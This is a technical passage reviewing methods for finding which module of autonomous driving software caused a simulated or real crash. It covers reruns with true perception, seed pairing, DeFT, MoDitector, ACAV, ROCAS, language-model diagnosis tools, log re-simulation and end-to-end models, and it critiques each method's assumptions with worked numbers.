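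Valle and colleagues faced the same problem when shortening failed tests. Their faster methods make several cuts provisionally, save the intermediate versions, and repeat runs only when needed. If the failure no longer recurs, they go back to an earlier version. They also found that the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because unrelated variation had less time to build up. Starting a replay closer to the crash could help in the same way, if the software's memory is also restored.

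### Pairing runs by seed

An engineer can hold some of the noise fixed by starting two runs from the same random seed, one with real perception and one with true perception. Suppose 100 such pairs, each with a different seed, give these results:

| | True perception crashes | True perception avoids the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Real perception crashes | 15 | 45 |
| Real perception avoids the crash | 5 | 35 |

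The crash rates are again 60% and 20%. If the seed fixes all the noise, the table also shows that true perception prevented 45 of the 60 crashes and caused five new ones. The estimated probability of necessity is then 45/60 = 0.75, whereas the crash rates alone only place it between 0.67 and 1.

Pairing can also make the difference in crash rates more precise. Let X be 1 if the run with real perception crashes and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the same for true perception. Then

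Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance is positive if the same seeds tend to be bad for both systems. Here it is 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.03, which lowers the variance from 0.40 to 0.34, so the engineer needs 15% fewer pairs for the same precision. If seeds that are bad for one system tend to be good for the other, pairing makes the estimate less precise. According to *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), the only way to measure how much pairing changed the variance is to repeat the runs without it.

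A seed doesn't control message delays or the order in which the computer runs its tasks. Amini and colleagues fixed the seeds they could control in CARLA and made it advance in step with the driving software, but the results still varied between runs. The substitution can break the pairing further if it changes how fast the modules run or how many random numbers the program draws. Buffalo and colleagues solve the random-number problem by naming each random event.

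Broken pairs can look convincing. If the seed had no effect, about 48 of 100 pairs would crash only with real perception and 12 would crash with both. Dividing 48 by 60 gives 0.8, which is just the share of true-perception runs that avoided the crash. It could be mistaken for a measured probability of necessity, but the real probability could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

To check the pairing, the engineer can run the unchanged system twice with each seed. At a 60% crash rate, two unrelated runs have different outcomes 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, while perfectly matched runs never do. If the measured rate is close to 48%, the seeds aren't matching the runs and the engineer should go back to the bounds. Applying the placebo test to one of the two runs also catches any disturbance from the oracle substitute's own software.

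Smaller changes preserve the pairing better. In the childbirth simulations of *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, runs with the same seed matched more closely when a preventive treatment covered 10% of cases than when it covered 90%. Similarly, correcting perception for one second should keep two drives more alike than correcting it for the whole drive.

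If the software and simulator can run in a fixed order with fixed timing, one rerun of each kind is enough for that timing. A real car will encounter many other timings, so it's still worth repeating the comparison with deliberately varied delays.

### DeFT: repeating the plan instead of the drive

Huai and colleagues avoid most of this variation by testing the planner alone. In one of their scenarios, Apollo passed a stationary car and then came to another car waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 simulations, it stopped behind the waiting car. In the other four, it pulled up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit the waiting car.

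DeFT, which stands for deterministic frame-based testing, turns a recorded drive into a series of planner tests. Each test needs the exact messages that the planner used for one plan: its route, the vehicle's position, the traffic lights and the predicted paths. When Huai and colleagues recorded these inside the planner, its response time rose by almost a quarter, which could itself have changed the drive. DeFT instead records the messages that the modules exchange anyway and reconstructs each input afterwards:

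1. The planner must have collected its input after the message that triggered it, usually a new set of predictions, and before it published the plan. DeFT picks a random time in between.
2. DeFT ignores messages sent after that time. Among the earlier ones of each type, it favours the newest but allows for delivery delays.
3. It never uses a message older than the one of the same type that it assigned to the previous plan.
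4. It runs the planner on these inputs in order, so that the planner's memory builds up as it did in the drive.

DeFT then compares each new plan with the recorded one. A plan is a list of positions and times, and the distance between two plans is

√ Σ [ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² + (yᵢ − yᵢ′)² ]

where the sum covers all the points, matched by time. If the distance is below a chosen limit, DeFT keeps the input as a test.

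The eight generators had produced 6,158 scenarios, including the 658 collisions. DeFT reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 recorded plans exactly (97%), while rerunning the whole scenario reproduced an average of 1,116 (0.5%). DeFT repeated the plan that led to the collision in every rerun of all 658 cases. Depending on the generator, this took 44% to 78% less time than rerunning the scenario until it crashed again. In a smaller trial on Autoware, DeFT's median distance from the recorded plans was zero.

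The 658 out of 658 result isn't directly comparable with the 471 collisions that always recurred. A rerun of the whole drive has to end in a collision, whereas DeFT only has to repeat one bad plan, and no vehicle moves during its tests.

DeFT also calls the planner faulty if one of its plans passes through a point where the vehicle would collide. That would include a planner that had never received the pedestrian's position, so DeFT's verdict doesn't separate planning from perception. An engineer could separate them for a single decision by computing new predictions from the true object list and running the planner on both the original and new predictions. Because the planner always gives the same output for the same input and memory, any change in the plan must come from the new predictions, and no control reruns are necessary. The engineer would still need closed-loop reruns to find out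 whether the new plan would have prevented the collision.

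## Can the responsible module be found without a rerun?

Reruns can take hours of simulator time, and nobody can repeat a drive on a real test track exactly, so engineers often look for the responsible module in the existing recording. A recording can show which modules made errors and when, but not what the vehicle would have done without those errors. Without that information, methods that don't change the modules' outputs usually rely on a rule or someone's judgement.

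### Reading the recording by hand

Fremont and colleagues had no practical alternative to diagnosing failures from recordings when they tested Apollo on a track with a pedestrian dummy. They played the recordings back in Dreamview, a viewer that displays the output of Apollo's perception, prediction and planning, and looked for the module that went wrong in each of the six runs that broke their safety requirement.

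The team attributed the one collision to a missed pedestrian, and four of the other runs to a planner that kept switching between yielding and overtaking. In the remaining run, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so it appeared safe to keep driving.

Fremont and colleagues list one module per run in their table and call these causes "hypothesized", which is fair. In the run where the car hit the pedestrian dummy, it first braked and then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated. Perception lost the dummy for at least a second, but a more cautious planner might have kept the car still for that second, having just braked for someone.

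It also covers only the unsafe runs. The other 17 runs on the track met the requirement. If the planner wavered in many of those too, wavering is a weaker explanation for the four failures. Checking this would only require more time in the viewer.

Reruns would have been a poor substitute here. Four track runs of the test case that produced the collision had minimum distances from 2.06 to 6.19 m. Each track run took 10 to 15 minutes, after eight people had spent half a day setting up. The team recreated the collision run in a simulator five times, but the simulated paths were on average almost 11 units away from the real one, by a worst-case measure that mixes metres and seconds.

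### Judging each module by what it received

Wang and colleagues turned this kind of inspection into formulas for their tool, MoDitector. The tool takes the true state of the road from the simulator and calculates an error for each module at each moment. In the table, D is the perception range and d is an object's distance from the ego vehicle. Overlap is the area that the reported and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover.

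| Module | Error at one moment | Counts as an error above |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1 − average of [ (D − d)/D × overlap ] over detected objects | 0.5 |
| Prediction | largest [ (D − d)/D × gap between predicted and expected position ] | 0.1 |
| Planning | number of points where the planned path hits an object's predicted path | 0 |
| Control | difference in position + difference in speed, planned against actual | 0.05 |

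The formulas are meant to exclude errors that a module inherits from earlier ones. For prediction, the "expected position" is the object's true future position plus perception's error at the start. If perception places a car 0.5 m too far left, a predicted path that stays 0.5 m too far left counts as perfect. The planner's error is based only on the objects it received, so a plan that runs over an undetected pedestrian has an error of zero.

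MoDitector then attributes a collision to a module only if that module alone exceeded its threshold in the last half second before the crash.

As printed, the perception formula penalizes correct detections of distant objects and ignores undetected objects. Suppose D is 100 m and perception reports two cars with perfect boxes, one 10 m away and one 95 m away. The average is (0.9 + 0.05)/2 = 0.475, so the error is 0.525 and perception fails the test despite making no mistake. If perception misses a pedestrian but boxes a car 10 m away perfectly, the error is only 0.1. The program may handle these cases better than the formula.

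The correction for prediction covers position but not velocity. If the tracker reports a walking pedestrian as standing still, prediction may well forecast that they will stay there. After half a second, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s is 0.7 m away from that forecast. For anyone nearby, this error far exceeds the threshold of 0.1, so the tracker's mistake is attributed to prediction.

The short window is a bigger problem. In the worked case, the stationary car has a stable track 2.4 s before the impact, and the perception output for it is accurate by the last half second. The ego vehicle is then 4.1 m away at 9.7 m/s and needs 7.9 m to stop, so every plan ends in a collision. Planning is therefore the only module with an error in that window, provided that control follows the plan, whereas ground-truth replay attributes the crash to perception.

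Wang and colleagues checked their attributions by rerunning the crashes with ideal output from the module they had identified as responsible, starting at its first error in the window. This prevented the crash in 89.2% of perception cases, 89.3% of prediction cases and all planning and control cases. For planning and control, the "ideal output" was to brake immediately, which would also prevent many crashes caused by bad perception. The perfect result for these cases is therefore weak evidence that the planner or controller was at fault.

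Even the 89% is surprisingly high for corrections that start at most half a second before impact. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², braking that late prevents a collision with a stationary object only at speeds up to 6 m/s (22 km/h). The collisions may have happened at low speed, or the other cars may have moved clear. Some collisions may also have failed to recur by chance, which would fit Amini and colleagues' results for the same software and simulator, Pylot in CARLA. Control reruns would show how many did.

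### Errors that would have been there anyway

When Wang and colleagues applied their rule to crashes that two existing falsifiers had found in Pylot, most didn't fit a single module.

| Falsifier | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Control | No single module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVFuzzer | 9 | 17 | 23 | 2 | 47 | 98 |
| BehAVExplor | 6 | 57 | 9 | 3 | 190 | 265 |

Both rows are for the same driving software, but prediction accounts for a third of the single-module crashes in the first row and three quarters in the second. The result depends heavily on where the falsifier searched, so a team that used only BehAVExplor might conclude, without enough evidence, that prediction was by far its weakest module.

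Crashes that can't be attributed to a single module don't necessarily have several causes, because some of the errors in them may have made no difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting just one module might prevent some of these crashes.

In the noise experiment, moderate errors in one module's output caused only a small share of previously uneventful drives to fail: 6% when boxes were up to 20% off, 17% when predicted paths were up to 0.5 m off, and 15% when planned paths were up to 0.2 m off.

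Errors that occur just before a crash may also be common in normal driving. Suppose perception exceeds its error threshold in 30% of all half-second windows, including those in uneventful drives. Then about 30% of crash recordings will show a perception error in the final half-second, even if perception has never caused a crash.

If the real figure in crash recordings is 45%, perception probably does cause some of them. Let c be the share of crashes that it causes, and suppose the other crashes contain perception errors at the ordinary rate. Then

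c + 0.3 × (1 − c) = 0.45

which gives c ≈ 0.21. Perception causes about a fifth of the crashes, and fewer than half of the crashes with a perception error in the window (0.21/0.45 ≈ 48%). The ordinary rate has to come from drives that were about as difficult as the crashes, because detectors make more errors in heavy traffic and rain whether or not anyone crashes.

MoDitector's search partly avoids this problem by looking for crashes in which only one module is likely to be responsible. It favours scenarios in which the chosen module makes large errors, the other modules make small ones, and the vehicle comes close to a collision. In the tests, it found about 217 single-module crashes, against 79 for the best of the other falsifiers. These crashes are useful for repairing one module, but they can't show which modules cause most crashes, because the search selected them for having only one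 likely cause.

### Comparing the plan with what happened next

A recording from a test track or a road has no simulator ground truth to compare it with. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the later part of a recording to check the earlier part. If the prediction module forecast that a car would stay in its lane and the car cut in two seconds later, the recording shows that the forecast was wrong.

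Their tool first discards stretches of the recording that have little to do with the accident, such as an empty road before a junction. This removed 62% of the frames on average while keeping 94% of those that their safety rules marked as critical. In one example, it cut 17 seconds to 4.

For each remaining critical frame, the tool draws a graph with time on the horizontal axis and distance along the ego vehicle's path on the vertical axis. The planned drive is a curve. Another car appears as a block that covers the stretch of road it occupies and the time it spends there, so a curve that enters a block means a collision. The tool draws one block for where the software expected the car to be and another for where it went, then checks for causes in this order:

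1. Prediction had marked the other car as one to ignore.
2. The plan avoids the expected block but enters the real one, so prediction got the car's path wrong.
3. The prediction was right, but the plan enters a block because of a risky decision, such as overtaking at a junction.
4. The decision was reasonable, but the planned speed leaves too little room.
5. The plan was safe, but the vehicle didn't follow it, for example because it skidded.

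In one accident, Apollo overtook a car at a junction because it had failed to predict the path of a second car. By the time it predicted that path correctly, it was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 m from the second car. It decided to yield but still hit the second car. If the wet road allowed braking at 4 m/s², stopping would have taken 14.7 m.

Sun and colleagues applied the tool to 110 accidents in Apollo and found possible causes for 103; the other seven were light scrapes. The tool identified 264 possible causes, about 2.6 per accident. "Vehicle out of control" appeared in every one of the 103, because they all took place in rain or snow. Skidding may well have contributed to many of them, but a finding that applies to every accident can't explain why some drives ended in accidents and others didn't. Running the tool on uneventful drives in the same weather would show how informative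 the finding is.

In a second test, the team put faults into Apollo's prediction and planning code and collected 1,206 accidents. The tool identified the right kind of cause in 96% of accidents from prediction faults and 86% of accidents from planning faults. When the tool found several causes, Sun and colleagues counted one as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others. This rule suits injected faults, which are active for most of the drive. It would work poorly when two missed detections each restart a planner's one-second wait, because the misses last a fraction of a second and the waiting takes up most of the log.

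Perception isn't among the tool's five kinds of cause, and none of the injected faults was in perception. The later recording can't fully make up for this, because its positions also come from the vehicle's own software. If perception never detects a car, that car has no block on the graph. If perception reports a car a metre out of place throughout, the car's "real" block is also a metre out of place.

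### Changing the road instead of the software

Feng and colleagues do rerun the scenario, but their tool, ROCAS, first changes the surroundings and leaves the driving software unchanged. It searches for the smallest change to the other road users, traffic lights, buildings or weather that prevents the accident.

One of the accidents ROCAS analyzed involved LAV, driving software that won the 2021 CARLA challenge. LAV stopped for no obvious reason in the middle of a roundabout. When ROCAS removed a red truck ahead, LAV drove through normally. From that angle, the truck had looked a little like a red traffic light.

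This gives two similar runs, one with the accident and one without. ROCAS compares the messages that the modules sent in each run. It scores the difference between two messages from 0 to 1, based on the share of their contents that differs. If two planning messages name the same lane but differ in 4 of 10 path points, the lane scores 0 and the path scores 0.4, for an average of 0.2. Lists of different lengths score 1, so if a distant phantom object appears in only one run, the two object lists count as completely different.

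Because the surroundings have changed, some messages differ from the start. ROCAS treats the differences in the first few seconds as background noise and looks for the moment when each module's output suddenly diverges further. It then works backwards from the control module, following a link only if the earlier module diverged at most three seconds before the later one. The first module to diverge along these links becomes the suspect.

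Finally, ROCAS searches that module's settings for a small change that prevents the accident in the original surroundings. Apollo has 1,114 settings, 222 of them in planning. Limiting the search to one module cut the number of settings to search by 86% on average. A search of all the modules found no such change in 12 hours.

In one type of accident, Apollo treated a slowly moving car as stationary and hit it. The car was travelling at 0.98 m/s, and Apollo classed anything below 0.99 m/s as stationary. The messages indicated that the fault was in prediction. The crash did not happen when the car's speed was raised to 1.2 m/s, or when the car kept its original speed and Apollo's threshold was lowered to 0.5 m/s.

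Feng and colleagues studied 144 accidents of 12 types and found a responsible setting for 10 of the types. For the other two, no setting could help. In one, other vehicles hit Apollo from the side or rear. In the other, LAV had no possible route to its destination and wandered off the road.

Changing a setting can prevent an accident without correcting the underlying fault. LAV's camera network estimates the probability that the car should brake, and LAV brakes when the estimate exceeds 0.1. The estimate for the red truck was about 0.2. Raising the threshold lets LAV pass the truck, but the network still mistakes trucks for traffic lights. In another case, LAV obeyed a traffic light meant for a different road, and ROCAS raised the threshold to 0.9. A car with that setting might drive through real red lights.

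The team checked for side effects on 200 slightly altered versions of the original drives, and each changed setting increased the number of completed trips. But small variations on a drive in which the car should have kept going are a poor test of whether it still stops when it should.

### Looking inside perception

The red truck also shows why "perception" can be too coarse an answer. The developers still need to know whether to change the limit, retrain the network or give more weight to another sensor.

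Engineers can often find the responsible module without driving again. They can use the recorded images and lidar points to run perception on the same frames with one part changed. Suppose a camera places a stationary car at 46 m because hard braking has tipped the vehicle's nose down, while the lidar correctly places it at 30 m. The step that combines the two estimates reports 40 m. If it reports 30 m when engineers leave out the camera's estimate, the camera was responsible for the error in the object list.

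The combining step may also be responsible. If it had given the camera less weight during hard braking, the reported distance would also have been close to 30 m. Parts of perception can therefore jointly cause a wrong distance, just as modules can jointly cause a crash. Whether the extra 10 m led to the crash is a separate question that depends on what the planner did with the distance.

### Asking a language model

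Zheng and colleagues replace the engineer at the viewer with language models. Their tool, HINT, first converts a recording into input for the models: a timeline of module outputs, the interval when the requirement was violated, and an overhead map of the scene. A model then lists possible faults and chooses which to check first.

For each check, the model runs a prepared script that retrieves the relevant evidence. It assesses whether the module's output makes sense given its input, and whether the rest of the drive fits that explanation. It then classifies any oddity as the original fault, a consequence of another module's fault, an attempt to compensate for one, or irrelevant. MoDitector's formulas have no equivalent of this classification.

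HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine real Apollo bugs in its benchmark (88.9%, 95% confidence interval 57% to 98%), taking about four steps per bug. Always answering "planning" would have been right for five. When Zheng and colleagues removed the scene description and left only numbers, HINT's accuracy fell to three out of nine and half the attempts ran out of time.

HINT also tries to locate the faulty code within the module. It reads the design documents and the source code separately, then looks for places where the code doesn't do what the documents describe. For seven of the nine real bugs, the faulty class (a named unit of code) was among its top five candidates. A short list of classes is far more useful to a developer than the name of a module with tens of thousands of lines.

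The benchmark leaves out the cases that matter most for ground-truth replay. It contains no perception faults, and every failure in it followed the faulty behaviour within five seconds. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the software first misclassified the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

Zheng and colleagues still had to run the scenarios to know the right answers. They kept a case only if the drive succeeded with the correct code and failed with the faulty code, and they ran each one at least three times. This is the but-for test, applied to a piece of code instead of a module's output. HINT can diagnose a new failure without this test only because its developers had already used the test to learn how far to trust HINT.

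#### Twelve incidents with heavy trucks

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, a study with Volvo Autonomous Solutions, tried something similar on driverless haulage trucks. Investigations there often start with a recording of several gigabytes and a short ticket whose timestamp can be several minutes late. The person who filed the ticket may also have suggested a cause, which a single language model tended to adopt in early trials.

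The researchers therefore divided the work among several sessions of the same model. One session evaluates the suggested cause, and the others see only a neutral description of the symptoms. Each uses a different method, such as tracing messages through the code or building a tree of possible faults. Explanations that several sessions reach separately rank higher.

The method was tested on 12 past incidents with known fixes. The faulty file was among its top three explanations in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single session with the same tools. The median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single session, but this is still very little compared with the cost of an engineer's day.

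An error in one module can start in another. In one case, a truck with a reduced speed limit sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that it should have treated as a forbidden drop. The fault was in a switch that allowed the search for impassable ground only below a certain speed. The truck had briefly gone too fast, which turned the search off, so it stopped detecting the edge. The person who reported the incident had blamed the speed control because of the excess speed.

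All three explanations from the single session followed the reporter's theory and missed the switch. In the divided version, a session that had not been given the theory found the switch, but the correct explanation ranked third because no other session found it. Agreement between sessions can be useful, but sessions that run the same model may also agree on the same mistake.

A ground-truth replay of this incident would probably have pointed to perception, because a true map of the ground includes the edge. That finding would be correct but incomplete, because the detector would have worked if the switch had let it run. Steadier speed control would also have kept the search on.

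Two engineers who knew the fixes also judged whether the explanations were right. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine cases, the other in only four. In three cases, the tool named a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. Finding the right place in the code is evidently easier than explaining the failure, so benchmarks that score only the location will make these tools look better than they are.

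### What each method needs and costs

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by hand | recording and a viewer | an engineer's time | settles on the first visible error |
| MoDitector's formulas | simulator truth, all module outputs | almost none after the drive | misses causes more than 0.5 s before impact |
| ACAV | recording from the vehicle | no reruns | can't blame perception |
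| ROCAS | simulator, access to settings | many reruns | adjusts a setting to hide another fault |
| HINT | recording, design documents, code | a few model steps per failure | untested on perception faults |
| Divided analysis for trucks | ticket, recording, code | about $9 per incident | may rank a correct lone finding too low |

The methods that don't need a rerun work best for choosing which reruns to do. Suppose a recording suggests three possible causes for a simulated crash. Ten control reruns and ten reruns with each cause corrected make 40 runs, which take 40 to 80 minutes at one to two minutes each. The recording also gives a start time for each correction. The tool by Wan and colleagues needs about ten reruns to find that time, but it doesn't need anyone to suggest a cause first.

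Sometimes the recording and the reruns point to different modules, as MoDitector's formulas and ground-truth replay do in the worked case. Both attributions can be right, since fixing either module would have prevented that crash.

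## Can the method be used on road logs and end-to-end models?

Ground-truth replay needs a true object list and a place in the driving system to insert it. Road logs don't contain a true list, because no simulator was there to record where everything was. End-to-end models, which are neural networks that turn sensor data into a driving plan, may have no place to insert one. Engineers can partly work around both problems, but each workaround adds its own errors to the attribution.

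### Labels instead of simulator truth

People can label a road log by hand, drawing boxes around the objects in the recorded images and lidar points. Offline perception software can produce the labels with less labor. It runs after the drive, so it can use later frames as well as earlier ones. A cyclist may be only a few grey pixels at 80 m but easy to recognize at 30 m, and the software can trace the track back to those first pixels. A rerun with these labels therefore gives the planner information about the cyclist earlier than any onboard system could have. As with a simulator's list of true objects, the engineer has to remove what the sensors couldn't have shown at the time.

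Gaps between labels cause a less obvious kind of hindsight. The nuScenes recordings have labels for two frames a second, and software has to fill in the rest. Suppose the car in front starts braking at 6 m/s² and the software assumes a constant speed between two labels. Its position is then wrong by at most 19 cm, but its speed is wrong by up to 1.5 m/s. When the braking starts, the filled-in label already gives the lower average speed, so the planner gets a warning before the car has slowed down.

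Missing labels are a bigger problem. The offline detector may share the onboard detector's weaknesses and miss the same stationary car. Because the score also uses the labels, no rerun can then reproduce the crash, and the engineer may dismiss a real failure as a fluke.

### What a replayed log can score

In open-loop replay, engineers run perception again on the recorded sensor data and compare its output with the labels. This is a fair test of a detector, old or new, because the images are real. But Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021) explains that open-loop replay can't show what would have happened if the safety driver hadn't taken over. The vehicle in the recording brakes when the driver braked, whatever the planner decides.

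Object-level re-simulation runs planning and control in closed loop, but not perception. In the version that the simulation company Applied Intuition describes, perception first runs on the recorded data and the software saves its detections. Planning and control then run on these detections, which the software shifts to match the simulated vehicle's new position. An engineer can run the simulation once with the recorded detections and once with the labels. If the vehicle crashes only with the recorded detections, perception as good as the labels would have prevented the crash.

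The safety driver's braking complicates this comparison. Suppose the driver is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² when the stationary car is 45 m away. A stable track forms 1.4 s later, when the vehicle has slowed to 6.7 m/s and is 30 m from the car. Without the braking, the vehicle would have been only 24 m away by then. In the re-simulation, the track should therefore appear at 30 m if it formed because the car was close enough, or at 24 m if the tracker needed 1.4 s more of images.

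With a planner that waits half a second, the vehicle needs 26.25 m to stop, so it stops in time on the first reading and hits the car at 4.9 m/s on the second. The log alone doesn't show which reading is right, or whether the driver needed to intervene.

Applied Intuition recommends re-simulating parts of the log without a disengagement and checking that the vehicle stays close to its recorded path. This is a good check on the software, but it is less reassuring about the seconds after a disengagement, when the simulated vehicle is supposed to leave that path.

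### Rendering what the sensors would have seen

Once the vehicle leaves the recorded path, the real detector needs images that are not in the log. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates them from the logged data. It represents the scene as many small, semi-transparent 3D blobs, fits these to the recorded images and lidar points, and renders the view from the vehicle's new position. A neural network then repairs blurred or broken parts of the rendered images.

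They tested the images on UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end models that can output the objects they detect. The table gives the models' detection scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Images | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.380 | 0.202 |
| Rendered from the recorded path | 0.265 | 0.170 |
| Rendered 3 m to the side | 0.242 | 0.149 |

AETHER did better than the other simulators in the comparison, but UniAD still lost 30% of its score when rendered images replaced real ones from the same positions. Moving 3 m sideways lowered its score much less. If UniAD misses a pedestrian in a rendered rerun, it might well have detected the same pedestrian on the road. Before blaming perception, an engineer should render the original path and check that the detections match those in the log.

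AETHER also labels each simulation step as trusted or untrusted. For UniAD, a step is trusted if the vehicle is within 3 m of the recorded path and its heading is within 10 degrees. For VAD, the distance limit is 2 m. These limits come from comparisons with images rendered along the recorded path, so even a trusted step includes the initial loss from rendering.

### Recorded traffic can't brake

Like the images in a log, the recorded movements of other road users fit only what the ego vehicle originally did. To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues ran four driving models in 55 reconstructed nuScenes scenes, with three slightly different starts and up to 12 seconds of driving. In one version, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. In the second, they followed their recorded paths but braked if something blocked the way.

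The ego vehicle was considered at fault in a collision unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. The table shows the number of episodes with each kind of collision, out of 656 pairs.

| Driving model | Not at fault, replayed | Not at fault, reactive | At fault, replayed | At fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 50 | 1 | 28 | 32 |
| UniAD | 52 | 0 | 26 | 29 |
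| GaussianFusion | 58 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| VAD | 35 | 0 | 35 | 46 |
| All | 195 | 9 | 113 | 139 |

Reactive traffic removed nearly all the collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault. With replayed traffic, 98% of these collisions were rear-end crashes, and only 6% followed braking harder than 4 m/s², so the models rarely caused them by stopping suddenly. More often, the models had probably driven more slowly than the human driver, while the car behind repeated its recorded motion.

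At-fault collisions rose by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10). Li and colleagues conclude that replayed traffic hides some crashes that the ego vehicle causes, but the interval includes zero. The reactive version also adds vehicles when fewer than five are moving nearby, so heavier traffic could explain part of any rise.

A rear-end crash in a replayed log is therefore weak evidence against any module. This includes a crash that occurs in a rerun because ground-truth perception made the vehicle brake earlier.

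Reactive traffic can cause the opposite error. AETHER's cars respond to the ego vehicle within one simulation step of 0.25 s, faster than most human drivers. If the ego vehicle stops on a fast road for a phantom object, these cars may avoid a crash that would have happened in reality. If one hits it from behind, the ego vehicle is still not at fault under the fault rule. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their traffic behaves like real drivers.

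With reactive traffic, 64% of the at-fault collisions happened in a trusted step. The team attributes these to "the planner", meaning the complete driving model, including perception. The flag helps separate the model's mistakes from the simulator's, but engineers still have to find out which part of the model failed.

### Stages inside an end-to-end model

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, calls an end-to-end model monolithic if it has no intermediate tasks. Such a model has no object list to correct. Modular end-to-end models, such as UniAD and VAD, keep separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, but developers train the stages together.

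End-to-end models still divide their stages differently from Apollo. UniAD can output a list of detected objects, but its planning stage reads features, the lists of numbers from which the network also computes the objects' boxes. Correcting a box in the output may therefore leave the plan unchanged. The stages also share features. *CausalVAD* (2026) treats VAD's bird's-eye-view features, an internal overhead picture of the scene, as a shared cause of errors in later stages. Even if engineers correct the detected objects, a mistake in that picture can still reach the planner through the map.

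Engineers need to let the model drive after the replacement, whatever they replace. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the perception input barely changed the usual open-loop scores on nuScenes, because the vehicle's own motion was enough to predict most of its path. Open-loop scores can also rank models differently from closed-loop driving. In *DriveE2E* (2025), VAD's plans had a smaller average error from the human path than UniAD's (0.89 m against 1.08 m), but UniAD drove better in closed loop.

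### Replacing the planning stage

The last part of an end-to-end model, the planner, is the easiest to replace. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) kept UniAD's perception and prediction fixed and replaced its learned planner with 16 hand-written ones. These planners read UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines, and returned a path in UniAD's format. They drove through 436 scenarios, most with extra cars inserted, in HUGSIM, which also renders images from real recordings.

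UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The outcomes with the best replacement were:

- in 31, the vehicle completed the route
- in 131, it also hit a car
- in the other 20, it hit no car but didn't complete the route

Look concludes that the 31 crashes "are due to the planner, not the perception". Attributing them to the planner is reasonable, since a different planner prevented them. But this doesn't rule out perception as a cause, because fixing the perception might also have prevented them.

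The replacement also drove more slowly at first, reaching 2.2 m/s after one second compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD's planner. The two vehicles' cameras therefore soon recorded different images, even though the same network processed them. The score rose most in scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds, so slower driving doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Look doesn't determine whether perception or planning caused the 131 crashes that occurred with both planners, because the study didn't include runs with the simulator's true boxes. Those runs would show which of these crashes better perception could have prevented.

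### Feeding true states to the planning stage

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) comes closest to that missing experiment. It compares VAD with PLUTO, a planner built to receive true object states and maps. It also tests two crossed versions, one that gives VAD's planning stages true inputs and one that combines PLUTO's planning design with VAD's learned perception. All four drove 220 test routes in CARLA. The driving score, out of 100, combines how much of the route the vehicle completed with penalties for infractions.

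| Planning design | Learned perception | True states | Gain from true states |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 44.31 | 48.76 | 4.45 |
| PLUTO | 61.37 | 64.74 | 3.37 |

Changing the planning design raised the score by 17.06 points with learned perception and 15.98 with true states. The Shapley formula assigns about 16.5 points of the 20.4-point total difference to planning and 3.9 to perception. VAD also improved without any true inputs. Its score rose to 56.38 after changes to how it represents its path, more weight on planning in training and a planner that ignores uncertain detections. This gain was almost three times the gain from true states.

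This is good evidence that VAD's low average score comes mostly from its planning. It doesn't show that planning caused any particular crash, because an average doesn't separate the crashes that true inputs prevented from any new ones they caused. Attributing individual failures would require comparing results route by route, with control reruns.

The gain also depends on how the true states are represented in the network's input. In the same study, another planner scored 37.80 when it received each lane as 20 points spread over the lane's full length, and 58.78 when the points covered only the stretch near the vehicle. Both versions used the true map, but on long lanes the first gave the planner too little detail about the road around the vehicle.

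Inserting true values into a model that has already failed can also introduce a new cause of failure. The model's later layers learned from imperfect features, in which positions jitter and distant objects are uncertain. Perfectly steady, certain objects may be unlike anything in their training data, so a crash after the replacement could come from the unfamiliar input. Retraining the later layers on true states avoids this, but then the rerun no longer tests the planner that crashed. The description of VAD's version with true inputs omits how the team trained it, which makes its score of 48.76 harder to interpret.

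A placebo test would show whether the conversion into features affects the driving by itself. The engineer passes the model's own detections through the same conversion as the true states, then lets the model drive.

### Editing a forecast or the scene

A smaller intervention changes a single estimate inside the network. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that receive the states of other vehicles instead of camera images. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read from a model's activations where another vehicle would be in one to four seconds. They then shifted those activations towards a different future position and used a second probe to read the ego vehicle's plan.

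The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the first model, 37 of 58 for the second and 40 of 64 for the third. In most cases, the team had moved the other car's forecast into the ego vehicle's path to see whether the ego vehicle would avoid it. The team corrected a wrong forecast in only 16, 5 and 13 cases, and these are the ones that resemble ground-truth replay. A probe read the plans from the network, and no vehicle drove them. So the experiment shows that these models use their forecasts, but not how many crashes correct forecasts would prevent.

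For a monolithic model, engineers can still change the scene, as ROCAS did when it removed the red truck. They could also leave every object in place and make the stationary car easier to see, for instance by clearing the fog. If the crash no longer happens, poor visibility probably contributed to it.

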